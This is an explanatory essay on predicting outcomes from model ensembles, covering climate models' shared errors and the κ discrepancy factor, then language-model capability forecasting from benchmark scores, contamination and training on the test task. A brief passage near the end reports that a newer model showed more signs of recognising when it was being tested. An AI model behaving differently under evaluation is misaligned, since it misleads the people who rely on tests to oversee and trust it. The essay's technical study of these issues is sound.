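- **κ = 0:** the Earth is at the centre of the models, which is the truth-centred reading.
- **κ = 1:** the Earth is as far from the centre as a typical model, which is the exchangeable reading.
- **κ above 1:** the Earth is typically further out than a model.

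The 16 models have an average ECS of 3.2 °C and a spread of 0.8 °C, so the standard deviation of the estimate for the Earth is 0.8 × √(κ² + 1/16) °C. It was 0.2 °C on the truth-centred reading and 0.82 °C on the exchangeable one. With κ = 1.2, it is 0.98 °C, and the 66% interval runs from about 2.3 to 4.1 °C. Adding more models at this κ could not bring the standard deviation below 0.96 °C.

Observed climate gives only a little information about κ. The correlation between two models' errors is κ²/(1 + κ²), so the error of a large multi-model average would level off at 71% of a single model's error if κ = 1 and at 77% if κ = 1.2. For CMIP3, it levelled off at more than half of a single model's error, which implies only that κ is above 0.58. Telling 71% from 77% would take many more independent places than a map of the Earth contains, and the result would apply only to the present climate.

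Chandler's version starts from the Earth instead. The models' consensus is the truth plus a shared error, and each model scatters around the consensus with its own variance, so an analyst can trust some models more than others. Sansom and colleagues say the two versions give identical results if every distribution is a bell curve and the priors match, but not in general. They prefer to start from the representative model because they find it more natural to think of the actual climate as what we know plus what we do not understand.

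Chandler suggested estimating the past shared error from the observed gap between the Earth and the consensus, then increasing it for the future. Sansom and colleagues object that a single gap carries very little information. If the Earth matched the consensus today, the estimated shared error would be zero, even if the match were luck.

### Multiplying the spread by κ

Sansom and colleagues build the discrepancy into a regression. They assume that the Earth follows the same regression line as the models, but they multiply its scatter around that line by κ, which must be at least 1. They describe κ as a measure of how much less informative the representative model is about the Earth than about a new climate model of the same kind. They take κ = 1.2 from Rougier, Goldstein and House, who suggested it for surface temperature. They think a larger value might suit processes that the models simulate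 badly, such as those where observations fall outside the models' range.

For the Cox constraint, setting κ = 1.2 raises the Earth's spread around the line from 0.59 to 0.71 °C. Adding the uncertainty in the line's height and in the observed Ψ, as before, gives a 66% range of about 2.08 to 3.52 °C, which is 18% wider than the range of 2.19 to 3.41 °C with κ = 1.

The number 1.2 is hard to judge on its own, but an analyst can translate it into degrees. If a shared omission could shift the Earth's ECS by about d in either direction, and s is the residual spread, then

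κ = √(1 + (d/s)²)

For the Cox constraint, κ = 1.2 corresponds to a possible shift of 0.39 °C. Climate scientists can debate the size of a feedback more easily than the value of κ.

### Winter warming in the Arctic

Sansom and colleagues applied their method to winter temperatures north of 45°N. They predicted each place's average temperature in 2069–2099 from its average in 1975–2005, under a scenario with moderate cuts in emissions. A known mechanism links the two along the edge of the sea ice. A model that is too cold today has too much ice, so it has more to lose and warms more.

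They kept 13 of the more than 40 models in CMIP5, allowing one per modelling centre and choosing models of similar resolution that shared as few components as possible. Rougier, Goldstein and House had done nearly the opposite, keeping the models most like one they knew well. Either choice can make it easier to treat the models as exchangeable, but models chosen to differ from each other should cover more of the uncertainty.

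The selection of models also changed the result. An earlier study used 22 CMIP5 models and found a much weaker relation north of Alaska. Four of the models that Sansom and colleagues excluded were strongly biased there, two too warm and two too cold, but all four warmed by similar amounts, so including them had flattened the fitted line.

Most of the 13 models had several runs with different weather, with 50 runs of the past and 39 of the future in total. Sansom and colleagues could therefore separate each model's climate from the weather in a particular run. Random weather in the predictor would otherwise have biased the slope.

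Observations are sparse in the Arctic, so the study combines four reanalyses. The real Arctic was 2 to 3 °C warmer than the representative model across most of the region, and 3.7 °C warmer near Devon Island in northern Canada. The representative model warms by 6.6 °C there, and each extra degree of present warmth lowers the expected warming by 0.6 °C. The constraint therefore lowers the expected warming by 0.6 × 3.7 = 2.2 °C, to 4.4 °C. The standard deviation of the projected warming falls from 3.9 to 3.2 °C.

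The reduction reached 3 °C elsewhere in the far north of Canada and was about 1 °C along most of the ice edge. The constraint cut the standard deviation by 20 to 30% around the ice edge.

Those cuts show the value of knowing the present temperature, but they don't show that κ = 1.2 is right, because κ widens the projection both with and without the constraint. Sansom and colleagues also predicted each model from the other 12, and the predictions passed a statistical test at all but two grid boxes. This exercise can't check κ either, because it uses a model in place of the Earth.

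North of Svalbard the slope has the opposite sign, so a warmer present implies more warming. The constraint adds 1.1 °C to projected warming that was already large, at 10.5 °C, and barely narrows the range. Sansom and colleagues found a similar relation over western Siberia and call the reason for it an open question. Yet their equations apply the models' slope to the Earth there just as they do at the ice edge, where the mechanism is well understood. Multiplying the scatter by κ does not allow for the possibility that the Earth's slope differs from the models'.

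### When extra uncertainty flattens the line

*Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles* uses a different formula for the discrepancy. Besides multiplying the models' variances and covariances by κ², it adds one variance to the predictor and another to the response. This is meant to prevent overconfident projections when the models agree closely.

Sansom and colleagues show that this has a side effect. A regression slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The extra variance in the predictor, D², increases the denominator and leaves the covariance alone, so the Earth's slope becomes

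β\* = β × κ²σₓ² / (κ²σₓ² + D²)

where β is the models' slope and σₓ their spread in the predictor. For the Cox constraint, σₓ is about 0.058. If κ = 1.2 and D = 0.03, the slope shrinks by 16%, from 12.06 to about 10.2. The Earth's Ψ is below the models' average, so the flatter line raises the central estimate from 2.80 to 2.87 °C.

Sansom and colleagues find it hard to defend using a flatter slope for the Earth. If physics explains the relation, the same slope should apply to the Earth as to the models. Their own method adds any extra variance to the Earth's distance from the line and leaves the slope unchanged. That is the better choice for an analyst who trusts the mechanism, but one who suspects that the relation is weaker in reality than in the models has a reason to want a flatter line.

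### A separate line for the Earth

Williamson and Sansom allow for doubt about the relation by giving the Earth its own intercept, slope and spread:

y\* = β₀\* + β₁\*x\* + r\*, where r\* has standard deviation σ\*

They centre the Earth's intercept and slope on the models' values and add uncertainty around both. For the Earth's spread, σ\*, they use a bell curve centred on the models' spread, with any negative part folded over to the positive side. Setting all the added uncertainty to zero gives the usual regression.

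The Earth has one Ψ and one ECS, and a single point doesn't determine a line, so it's unclear what the Earth's slope could mean. Williamson and Sansom explain it with a thought experiment. Suppose modelling centres produced so many models of the current generation that you knew their line exactly. The next generation will have finer grids and better parameterizations, and its line will be somewhat different, though you may not know whether it will be steeper or flatter. Imagine that this improvement continues, with a large ensemble at every stage. The Earth's line is the limit that the models' lines approach.

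They compare this to *reification*, which Goldstein and Rougier introduced in 2009. The models in the limit must still be imperfect, though, because perfect models would be replicate Earths, which give no useful line.

The thought experiment is useful because analysts can look at how a relation has changed from one generation to the next. The snow constraint held in three generations, which is a good reason to expect only small changes in future. The Cox relation was much weaker in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, so analysts should allow for a substantial change in its slope. But differences between generations reflect only the errors that modellers have corrected. If every generation leaves out the same process, the relation could stay the same and still be wrong for the Earth.

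### The Cox constraint with doubts included

Williamson and Sansom first tried adding as much uncertainty to the Earth's intercept, slope and spread as the fit already had. The 66% range for the Cox constraint hardly changed, at 2.17 to 3.43 °C. But the probability that the Earth's slope was zero or negative was still less than one in a thousand, which implies very high confidence in a relation found in 16 models.

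They therefore worked out a guide that starts from the analyst's confidence in the physical argument:

1. Choose a confidence level, such as 90%. This leaves 10% doubt, and the remaining steps use half of it, 5%.
2. Make the slope uncertain enough to have a 5% chance of being below zero.
3. Make the intercept uncertain enough to have a 5% chance of exceeding 3 °C, the middle of the IPCC's range. With a slope of zero, the line would be flat at the current best estimate of ECS.
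4. Make the Earth's spread uncertain enough to have a 5% chance of exceeding 1.5 °C, their figure for the current uncertainty about ECS. With a spread that large, the constraint would teach us nothing.

The table gives the resulting ranges for the Earth's ECS. The last column shows the κ, calculated separately, that would produce about the same 66% range.

| Confidence in the relation | Chance of a negative slope | 66% range | 90% range | Matching κ |
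|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (99%) | 0.5% | 2.19 to 3.43 °C | 1.59 to 4.04 °C | 1.0 |
| Very likely (90%) | 5% | 2.09 to 3.53 °C | 1.36 to 4.28 °C | 1.2 |
| Likely (66%) | 17% | 1.81 to 3.79 °C | 0.81 to 4.75 °C | 1.7 |
| Even odds (50%) | 25% | 1.56 to 4.05 °C | 0.32 to 5.25 °C | 2.2 |

The "very likely" range is almost the same as the one from κ = 1.2. The two methods differ more at 90%, where κ = 1.2 with bell curves gives 1.56 to 4.04 °C. Williamson and Sansom also treat the Earth's spread as unknown, which makes extreme values of ECS more probable.

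In this scheme, the bottom row's label, "even odds", means a 25% chance that the slope is negative. The label is misleading because it sounds like a 50% chance that the relation is absent in reality.

The ranges widen fairly slowly because the Earth's Ψ, 0.13, is not far from the models' average of 0.167. Tilting the line about that average therefore changes its height at the Earth's Ψ only a little. Even if there were no relation and the estimate of ECS returned to about 3 °C, the central estimate based on the relation would be only 0.2 °C too low.

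Doubt has a larger effect on Sherwood's mixing index. Its 66% range widens from 3.59–5.02 °C to 3.19–5.48 °C at "very likely" and 2.61–6.04 °C at "likely". The range from Brient and Schneider's constraint, which is based on how low clouds reflect sunlight, widens from 3.10–4.31 °C to 2.52–4.88 °C at "likely". The range from another cloud constraint, by Zhai and co-authors, barely changes, probably because its slope was already so uncertain that the guide added little.

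Williamson and Sansom don't say which confidence level the Cox constraint deserves, because they are not physicists.

They warn against using the guide for a correlation found by searching through model output. Even the "even odds" range, at 2.5 °C wide, is narrower than the IPCC's 3 °C range, so a researcher could claim to have learned something from a coincidental correlation.

### Where a wider range is not enough

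As Sansom and colleagues say, nobody can estimate the future discrepancy from data, because there are no observations of the future Earth. They think one could in principle estimate the past discrepancy, but only from an extremely long record, because the Earth's distance from the models changes slowly. The value of 1.2 began as a judgement about surface temperature, so using it for the Cox constraint means assuming that it also suits a response to carbon dioxide over centuries. Sansom and colleagues suggest the spread within a family of closely related models as a possible lower limit for the discrepancy. That could rule out a value that is far too small, but not one that is too large.

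A more serious problem is that the central estimate stays at about 2.80 °C in every row of the table. Williamson and Sansom acknowledge that changing the confidence level will never move it. This is odd, because people who doubt a relation usually suspect that it is weaker than it looks. They centre the Earth's slope on 12 with equal uncertainty on both sides, so greater doubt makes slopes of 24 and zero more plausible by the same amount.

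This makes little difference for the Cox constraint, since 2.80 °C is already close to 3 °C, but it matters for Sherwood's index. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the relation holds for the Earth and a 50% chance that the index is irrelevant. Your estimate is about 4.3 °C in the first case and 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C, in the second. Combining the two puts the median at about 3.9 °C, but Williamson and Sansom's method would leave it near 4.3 °C. The shrinking slope that Sansom and colleagues criticize would at least move the estimate in the right direction.

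If the sign of a shared error is known, the analyst needs to shift the estimate as well as widen the range. Suppose climate scientists had good evidence that every model left out a feedback that adds 0.3 °C to the Earth's ECS, give or take 0.2 °C. Correcting for it raises the Cox estimate to 3.10 °C and gives a 66% range of about 2.46 to 3.74 °C. If the analyst instead treats the error as equally likely to be positive or negative, with the same typical size, the range is about 2.10 to 3.50 °C. Its lower end is below that of the original range, even though the evidence is that ECS is higher than the models suggest.

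The equations don't require the discrepancy to average zero. Williamson and Sansom say that researchers may substitute other distributions where they have physical knowledge, and knowing the sign of a missing feedback is a clear reason to do so. Physical knowledge should also limit the tails of the distribution. The 95% range at "even odds" runs from −0.45 to 5.97 °C, so it includes negative values of ECS, which would mean that the planet cools when carbon dioxide doubles. Williamson and Sansom say that a negative ECS would be hugely surprising in a climate model.

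### An ice age with observations

The discrepancy is more useful when people have observed the response, even imperfectly. Astfalck and colleagues reconstructed sea-surface temperature and sea ice for the coldest part of the last ice age from 13 climate simulations, temperatures inferred from sea-floor sediment, and estimates of how far the ice extended.

They gave the temperature discrepancy an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.61 °C at every place, and assumed that errors at nearby places tend to be in the same direction. They based these values on experts' judgement rather than setting them as a multiple of the models' spread. The sediment data then moved the estimates away from the models' average. For example, the data lowered the estimated sea temperature off the west coasts of North America and Africa, where the models probably underestimate how much cold water rises from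 below.

The final estimate differed so much from the models that all 13 simulations fell outside the range Astfalck and colleagues considered plausible. So did the average of recent simulations that researchers often use to drive ice-sheet models. When Astfalck and colleagues ran an ice-sheet model with 24 plausible reconstructions instead, most of the reconstructions produced lower ice than that average did.

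They also corrected for errors whose direction they knew. Sediment from the Nordic seas contains the shells of tiny organisms that rarely live under ice, so it mostly records warm spells. On experts' advice, they assumed that temperatures estimated from this sediment were 2 °C too high. Their combination of models and discrepancy also made the poles warmer than anyone believed, and they fixed this by adding artificial observations of −1.92 °C at 80°N and 80°S.

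An analyst estimating ECS can make the same kinds of judgement but has no equivalent of the sediment, so the analyst's initial choice of discrepancy will remain in the final estimate.

### A judgement that others can see

Although nobody can measure the discrepancy, guessing its size is better than leaving it out, because leaving it out is also a guess. The usual regression sets the additional uncertainty to exactly zero, and its readers may not notice that anyone made a choice. Williamson and Sansom say that these doubts are otherwise "swept under the carpet". Sansom and colleagues value κ because the analyst must state openly how informative the models are about the Earth. Rougier and colleagues called having to make such judgements explicit "surely a good thing".

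This is a good answer as long as κ is treated as a judgement. Sansom and colleagues adopted κ = 1.2 "for consistency" with the earlier work, and a value that passes from one paper to the next can start to look like a measurement. An analyst can guard against this by reporting results for several values. For the Cox constraint, the 66% range is 2.19 to 3.41 °C with κ = 1, 2.08 to 3.52 °C with κ = 1.2, 1.92 to 3.68 °C with κ = 1.5 and 1.65 to 3.95 °C with κ = 2. Setting κ = 2 allows for a shared error of about 1 °C in either direction, and anyone who proposes it should be able to name a process that could have so large an effect.

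## Predicting a new language model within the range of existing ones

A new language model is the same kind of thing as the models in the ensemble. Developers train all of them on large amounts of text, and anyone with access to the new model can give it the same tests. The forecaster still has to ask whether knowing which model it is should change the prediction, but data can answer that question, often within months.

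The truth-centred reading does not apply to language models, because developers build them for different purposes, such as writing code or covering many languages, and there is no true level of capability for the models to scatter around. The prediction interval is therefore the remaining option.

The forecaster can also measure κ, instead of relying on judgement as we must for the Earth. Once you have predicted the results of 20 new models and seen the actual results, you can estimate κ by dividing your typical error by the residual spread of the old models. With 20 independent errors, the estimate has a standard error of about 16%, so you would probably notice a κ of 1.5 but could not reliably tell 1.2 from 1.

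### From benchmark scores to a harder task

Ruan and colleagues started with 77 *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models came from 21 *families*, each a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at several sizes. Llama-2, for example, comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The method has three steps.

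1. *Reduce the scores.* The models had scores on eight benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, then the next such sum, and so on. The first component is close to an average of all the scores and explains nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explain about 97%.
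2. *Relate the components to compute.* Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Within a family, each component S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute: S = θ_f log C + ν_f. The subscript f means that each family has its own slope and intercept.
3. *Fit the harder task.* If Y is the share of the harder task that a model gets right, then ln(Y/(1 − Y)) = α + β·S. This gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that stays between 0 and 1.

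Since each component is a weighted sum of scores, the finished formula can go straight from the benchmarks to the harder task. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K itself out of the predictors and obtained

ln(Y/(1 − Y)) = 1.53 MMLU + 1.30 ARC + 1.22 HellaSwag + 0.75 Winogrande + 0.16 TruthfulQA + 0.13 XWinograd + 1.92 HumanEval − 5.97

The names on the right are benchmarks. The two with the largest weights are MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and HumanEval, which tests programming. The largest Llama-2 model scored 0.70 on MMLU and 0.30 on HumanEval. With its other five scores included, the right-hand side comes to −1.58, which corresponds to a prediction that the model will solve 17% of the problems. A second formula covers *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the prompt includes examples of step-by-step reasoning. It predicts 60% for the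 same model.

The formula can also express one model family's capability as the compute another family would need to match it. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on text written by other models, used 2.3 × 10²² operations in training. From its scores, the formula predicts the same GSM8K result as for a Llama-2 model trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 27 times as many. Ruan and colleagues call the Phi family a clear outlier in efficiency. They think this is probably because the count excludes the compute used to write the family's training text.

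A prediction of Phi-2's performance from its compute alone would therefore have been badly wrong. The second step has a family subscript and the third has none, so the method assumes that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and that family adds nothing once you know a model's capability. In the terms used for climate models, language models are conditionally exchangeable given their benchmark scores, but not given their compute.

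### Forecasts that came due

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the 47 of 77 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2, then used them to predict how the other 30 would perform. The harder tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and two kinds of arithmetic. Earlier researchers had called these abilities *emergent* because performance seemed to jump from chance to a high level at some size. The curves predicted the 30 models' performance well, and much better than curves based on compute did. Many of the 47 models were already close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks, which made prediction trivial, so the team lowered the compute limit for those tasks to a quarter of its usual value.

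BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used more than four times the compute limit, but its scores on most of the benchmarks are close to those of the smallest original Llama, which was in the fit. So the test included targets both inside and beyond the fitted range of scores.

The prediction of GPT-4's performance as an agent rests on much less evidence. Ruan and colleagues had results for 27 instruction-following models on one or both of two agent benchmarks, and they held out the top 10% on each, which is at most three models. When they instead held out a fifth of the models on one benchmark, the predictions were somewhat too low.

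Ruan and colleagues ran a stronger test on models that did not exist when they published their fitted formulas in May 2024. They promised then to check the formulas four months later, and by 1 September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open model Meta had released. The formulas predicted performance on the emergent tasks well. On GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting, the predictions were "a bit off", though more accurate than predictions based on compute.

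This check is better evidence than any climate scientist can have for a constraint on ECS, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the results. But of the six new families that Ruan and colleagues name, all except Jamba came from developers whose models were already in the original set, so the check is stronger evidence about new models from those developers than about a new developer's first model.

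A different kind of failure occurred on one of the earlier tasks, writing words in the phonetic alphabet. The curves did not follow the trend, possibly because none of the benchmarks measures a similar skill. Leaving a skill out of the benchmarks widens the scatter around the curve, but it breaks conditional exchangeability only if you know which models have the skill, for instance because you know one developer trained on dictionaries.

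Six of the eight benchmarks have since lost much of their value as predictors. All six came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides that ranking's history into four periods and finds all six benchmarks saturated by the third. By then, more compute brought little or no gain in the best scores on any of them except MMLU. When two models both score near the maximum, the benchmark can't show which is better. Ruan and colleagues also got reasonable forecasts on three harder benchmarks from the leaderboard's second version, but they fitted those curves after the new models had appeared.

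Later papers keep the general approach but differ on what to include. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes observational scaling laws as more accurate than laws based on compute or parameter counts. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises another benchmark-score scaling law for ignoring systematic differences between model families, which may make its predictions less accurate.

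One way to deal with those differences is to use a predictor that contains more information about each model, so that knowing the model's name adds less to the forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its accuracy earlier in training and its errors on individual pieces of text. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

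### Families and descendants

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that models within one family may differ in efficiency, and that their method doesn't account for this. A forecaster can still do better than treating all 77 models as unrelated, because families are natural groups for partial exchangeability.

Suppose the models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that half of the variance comes from differences between families. The prediction then depends on how much you know about the new model's relatives:

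- **The model starts a new family.** You know nothing about the family's distance from the curve, so the standard deviation is the full 5 points.
- **The model joins a family with four known members.** If those four lie 4 points above the curve on average, you should expect the new one to lie 3.2 points above it. The standard deviation falls to 3.9 points.

Models in the same family also resemble each other, so the ensemble contains less evidence than its size suggests. With an average of 3.7 models per family and a correlation of 0.5 between relatives' distances from the curve, 77 models determine the height of the curve about as well as 33 unrelated ones. A fair test of predictions for a new model should leave whole families out of the fit, for the same reason that a climate scientist should leave out a near-copy of the model being predicted. Splitting the models by compute doesn't do this.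 It put the smallest Llama-2 in the fit and its two larger relatives among the models to be predicted.

The problem is much larger in collections of *post-trained* models, which are base models given further training to follow instructions, solve problems or specialise in a subject. Anyone can download an open base model and do this. For each period of their data, Zhang and colleagues list the base models with at least ten descendants. In the first period, up to June 2024, ten base models had 436 descendants in total, and more than two-thirds came from two of them, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Over all four periods, Llama-3-8B had 633.

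Zhang and colleagues use the base model's training compute as the predictor, so all the descendants of one base have the same x-value and form a vertical column on a plot. A tall column provides a lot of information about what further training can do to that base, but very little about how scores rise with compute. If sharing a base gives two descendants' scores a correlation of just 0.3, 167 descendants (the number from Llama-3-8B in the first period) provide about as much information about the average score at that compute as three or four unrelated models.

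The other 633 descendants of Llama-3-8B are the right comparison for predicting one more descendant, but they count as only a single case for predicting a new base model with the same compute, because they all derive from the same base model.

Some models also differ greatly from others built on the same base. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.83 on a set of reasoning tasks and 0.48 on hard mathematics. The next best model with that base scored 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues don't try to establish the cause, but they note that other people usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated high score may come from fitting the benchmark or from leaked questions. This model's name begins with "Benchmaxx", which suggests fitting to the benchmark, so most forecasters would want to know the name before predicting anything else about the model.

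### Why the release date is informative

Test questions can leak into training data through cheating or by accident, but developers can also raise a benchmark score legitimately, by training on material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. It includes adding question-and-answer text to the training data and choosing the data by how well trial models do on benchmarks. Developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023.

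Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models and fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is training compute, c is the point at which a model starts to do better than chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the label question as a number. It measures how much you should change your prediction on learning that a model is new, if you already know its compute.

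θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then gave all 56 models the same extra training before the tests, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ fell to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. They treated each model family as a group when calculating the uncertainty, so that a few large families could not make the result look more certain than it was.

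Compute predicted the scores more closely after the extra training than before, so the training didn't wipe out the differences due to compute. This is evidence against the objection that so much extra training might wipe out real differences between old and new models along with the artificial ones.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They gave the extra training only to older models, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 higher on GSM8K than copies without it. These gains were slightly larger than the newer models' advantage. They also tested models on ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by which answer the model finds most probable as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method, but a similar gap appeared when the same questions listed four options, as MMLU does. The newer models had probably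 become better at multiple-choice tests rather than memorising particular answers.

These results rule out treating old and new models as exchangeable given compute. Their consequences for a forecaster who uses benchmark scores are less clear, because those scores have also risen. If a new model scores 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than an older model at the same compute, the predicted gain depends on which of Ruan and colleagues' two agent benchmarks is being forecast. Their formula for AgentBench gives GSM8K a small negative weight, so a predicted score of 50% rises only to 52%. Their formula for AgentBoard relies heavily on GSM8K, so a predicted score of 50% rises to 60%.

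Whether those ten points are an error depends on what the extra training did. If practice on mathematics problems also makes a model a better agent, the prediction may be right. If it only makes the model better at problems like those in GSM8K, the prediction is up to ten points too high, and knowing the date would help correct it. The forecaster can find out which is true by adding the date to the regression as a second predictor and checking whether newer models fall below the curve. The other remedy is to give every model the same extra training before measuring x, but outsiders often can't train commercial models.

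Zhang and colleagues ran nearly this check on two mathematics tests. AIME 2025 is a competition exam whose questions became public in February 2025, so only models released later could have trained on them. MATH-500 is older than every model in the comparison. They predicted each model's AIME score from its MATH-500 score and added a term for release after the exam. Across 90 models, those released after the exam scored somewhat higher than predicted, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. This is weak evidence in either direction, and Zhang and colleagues say that modest contamination remains possible.

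### How high the best descendants reach

A developer planning a new model may care less about the average result than about how well the model could perform after good further training. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a boundary that 98% of post-trained models should fall below. They used published results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. The models were released between 2022 and 2026. The main ensemble is the set of open models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six benchmarks covering instruction-following, reasoning, hard mathematics and expert knowledge.

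The boundary is again a sigmoid in the logarithm of the base model's compute. The fitting procedure puts the curve near the top of the models, rather than through the middle as ordinary regression would, by weighting a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (0.98/0.02 = 49). Zhang and colleagues preferred this to tracking the best model at each level of compute, because the best of 600 descendants will usually outscore the best of 20 even if the two bases are equally good.

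At 10²⁴ training operations, slightly more than Llama-3-8B used, the estimated boundary is 83% for instruction-following and 54% for hard mathematics. These figures describe the models that people chose to make and submit, which, like the CMIP models, are not a random sample. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model family missing from the data could have a higher boundary.

To test whether the boundary holds for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and measured the share of the next period's models that fell below it. The *coverage error* is the difference between that share and 98%. This error stayed within 2 percentage points on four of the six benchmarks. They conclude that a boundary based only on compute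 transfers reliably to the next generation of open models.

The boundary is supposed to leave out only 2% of models, so if coverage falls two points, from 98% to 96%, the share of models above the boundary doubles to 4%. A planner who expects one new model in 50 to exceed the boundary would see one in 25 exceed it.

Errors in the other direction can't be larger than 2 points, because coverage can't go above 100%. No model could exceed a boundary set at a perfect score, so that boundary would have a coverage error of exactly 2 points. Coverage therefore needs a second measure alongside it that also penalises a boundary for being too high. Zhang and colleagues report the average penalty from the fitting procedure, which on new models was about a fifth lower for the sigmoid than for a flat boundary that ignored compute. Across all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's average absolute coverage error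 was 2.2 points on new models and 1.8 on the models used in the fit, so most of the error was present before any time had passed.

Small shortfalls are also hard to detect. If the boundary were exactly right, you would expect four of 200 unrelated models to fall above it, but eight or more would do so about 5% of the time. That would happen more often if many of the 200 shared a base model.

Hard mathematics was the clearest exception. More new models than expected exceeded the boundary, especially between the first period and the second. Instruction-following drifted in the same way, but less. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the mathematics boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of that increase may reflect compute, because developers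 can train a model of the same size on more text. But a forecaster who knew a model's size and ignored its release date would have had almost no idea how well it could do at mathematics.

A plausible explanation for the difference between the benchmarks is that base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so further training adds little, even as it improves. On hard mathematics and instruction-following, base models start far below the boundary, so the result depends mostly on further training, which developers keep improving. Compute therefore predicts knowledge well but is a poor predictor of skills that depend on a changing training recipe. For those skills, the forecaster needs to include the date as a predictor or refit often.

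The periods on the leaderboard were only about three months apart. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were never on the leaderboard. The old boundaries still lay above the best of these models on most benchmarks, and mathematics was again the main exception. This test covers a longer period but is less exact, because a boundary that is too high would also pass.

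In the rolling tests from one period to the next, Zhang and colleagues scored a new model only if its compute lay within the range that both periods covered, to avoid extrapolating. This excluded descendants of any base model with more compute than all those in the previous period, so the 2-point figure applies only to new models with no more compute than some model already in the ensemble.

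## Extrapolating beyond the strongest existing language model

The best language model of late 2027 hasn't been trained yet, so it has no benchmark scores. To predict how well it will do on some hard task with a formula like Ruan and colleagues', you have to forecast those scores first. They will probably be higher than any in the ensemble, so you can't use existing models to check whether the curve continues as before. The target's label is also informative before you have any data, because you picked this model for being the strongest and newest of its time.

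The Earth is easier to handle on each of these points. Scientists have measured its Ψ with a small error of known size. The measured value, 0.13, is only about 0.6 standard deviations below the climate models' average, so some models fall below it and others above. And nobody picked the Earth for having an extreme climate. But several earlier forecasts of this kind for language models can already be checked against what happened.

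### What "the best model" means

Choosing a target by the value of its predictor does not by itself bias the forecast. If you forecast the hard-task performance of whichever model has the highest benchmark score, you have selected only on the benchmark score, which doesn't change the distribution of hard-task performance given that score.

Selecting a model for its high score on the hard task (the response), however, requires raising the line's prediction. Suppose ten developers release models with equal benchmark scores, and the models scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. (A logit is ln(Y/(1 − Y)), the scale on which Ruan and colleagues' S-shaped curve becomes a straight line.) The best of the ten on the hard task will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.46 logits, above the line. If the line predicts 73%, the best model will score about 81%. Someone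 forecasting "the best AI" has to add this difference, but someone forecasting one developer's next model does not.

Being the newest model is harder to correct for. New models come from new training methods, and a new method can change how benchmark scores relate to everything else, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for training on the test task. For example, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. If newer models increasingly behave differently under test, their scores may predict performance in ordinary use less well than older models' scores did.

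### What the standard interval leaves out

The textbook prediction interval widens with distance from the data, but this does little to account for the added uncertainty of extrapolation, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Forty models score 12% on average on a hard task, which is −2 logits. Each standard deviation of benchmark capability adds 0.75 logits, and the residual spread is 0.3. You expect the new model to be 4 standard deviations above the average, so the line gives −2 + 4 × 0.75 = 1 logit, or 73%. The standard error for a new point is

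0.3 × √(1 + 1/40 + 4²/39) = 0.36 logits

The error would be 0.30 for a model of average capability. Extrapolating four standard deviations from the average raises it by only a fifth, and the 95% range is 57 to 85%.

The increase is small because the formula assumes that a single slope applies everywhere. It accounts only for the error in estimating that slope from 40 scattered points, which has a standard error of 0.3/√39 = 0.048. With 4,000 models, this error would be about a tenth as large. But all 4,000 could be weaker than the target, and the larger sample would then give no new information about what happens above the strongest of them.

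Williamson and Sansom gave the Earth its own slope. If the target here also has its own slope, and it differs from the models' slope with a standard deviation of 0.2, then uncertainty about the slope adds an error of 0.8 logits at 4 standard deviations from the average. The total error becomes √(0.36² + 0.8²) = 0.88 logits, and the 95% range becomes 33 to 94%.

| Target's distance above the average | Standard error, one fixed slope | Standard error, slope may differ |
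|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.88 |

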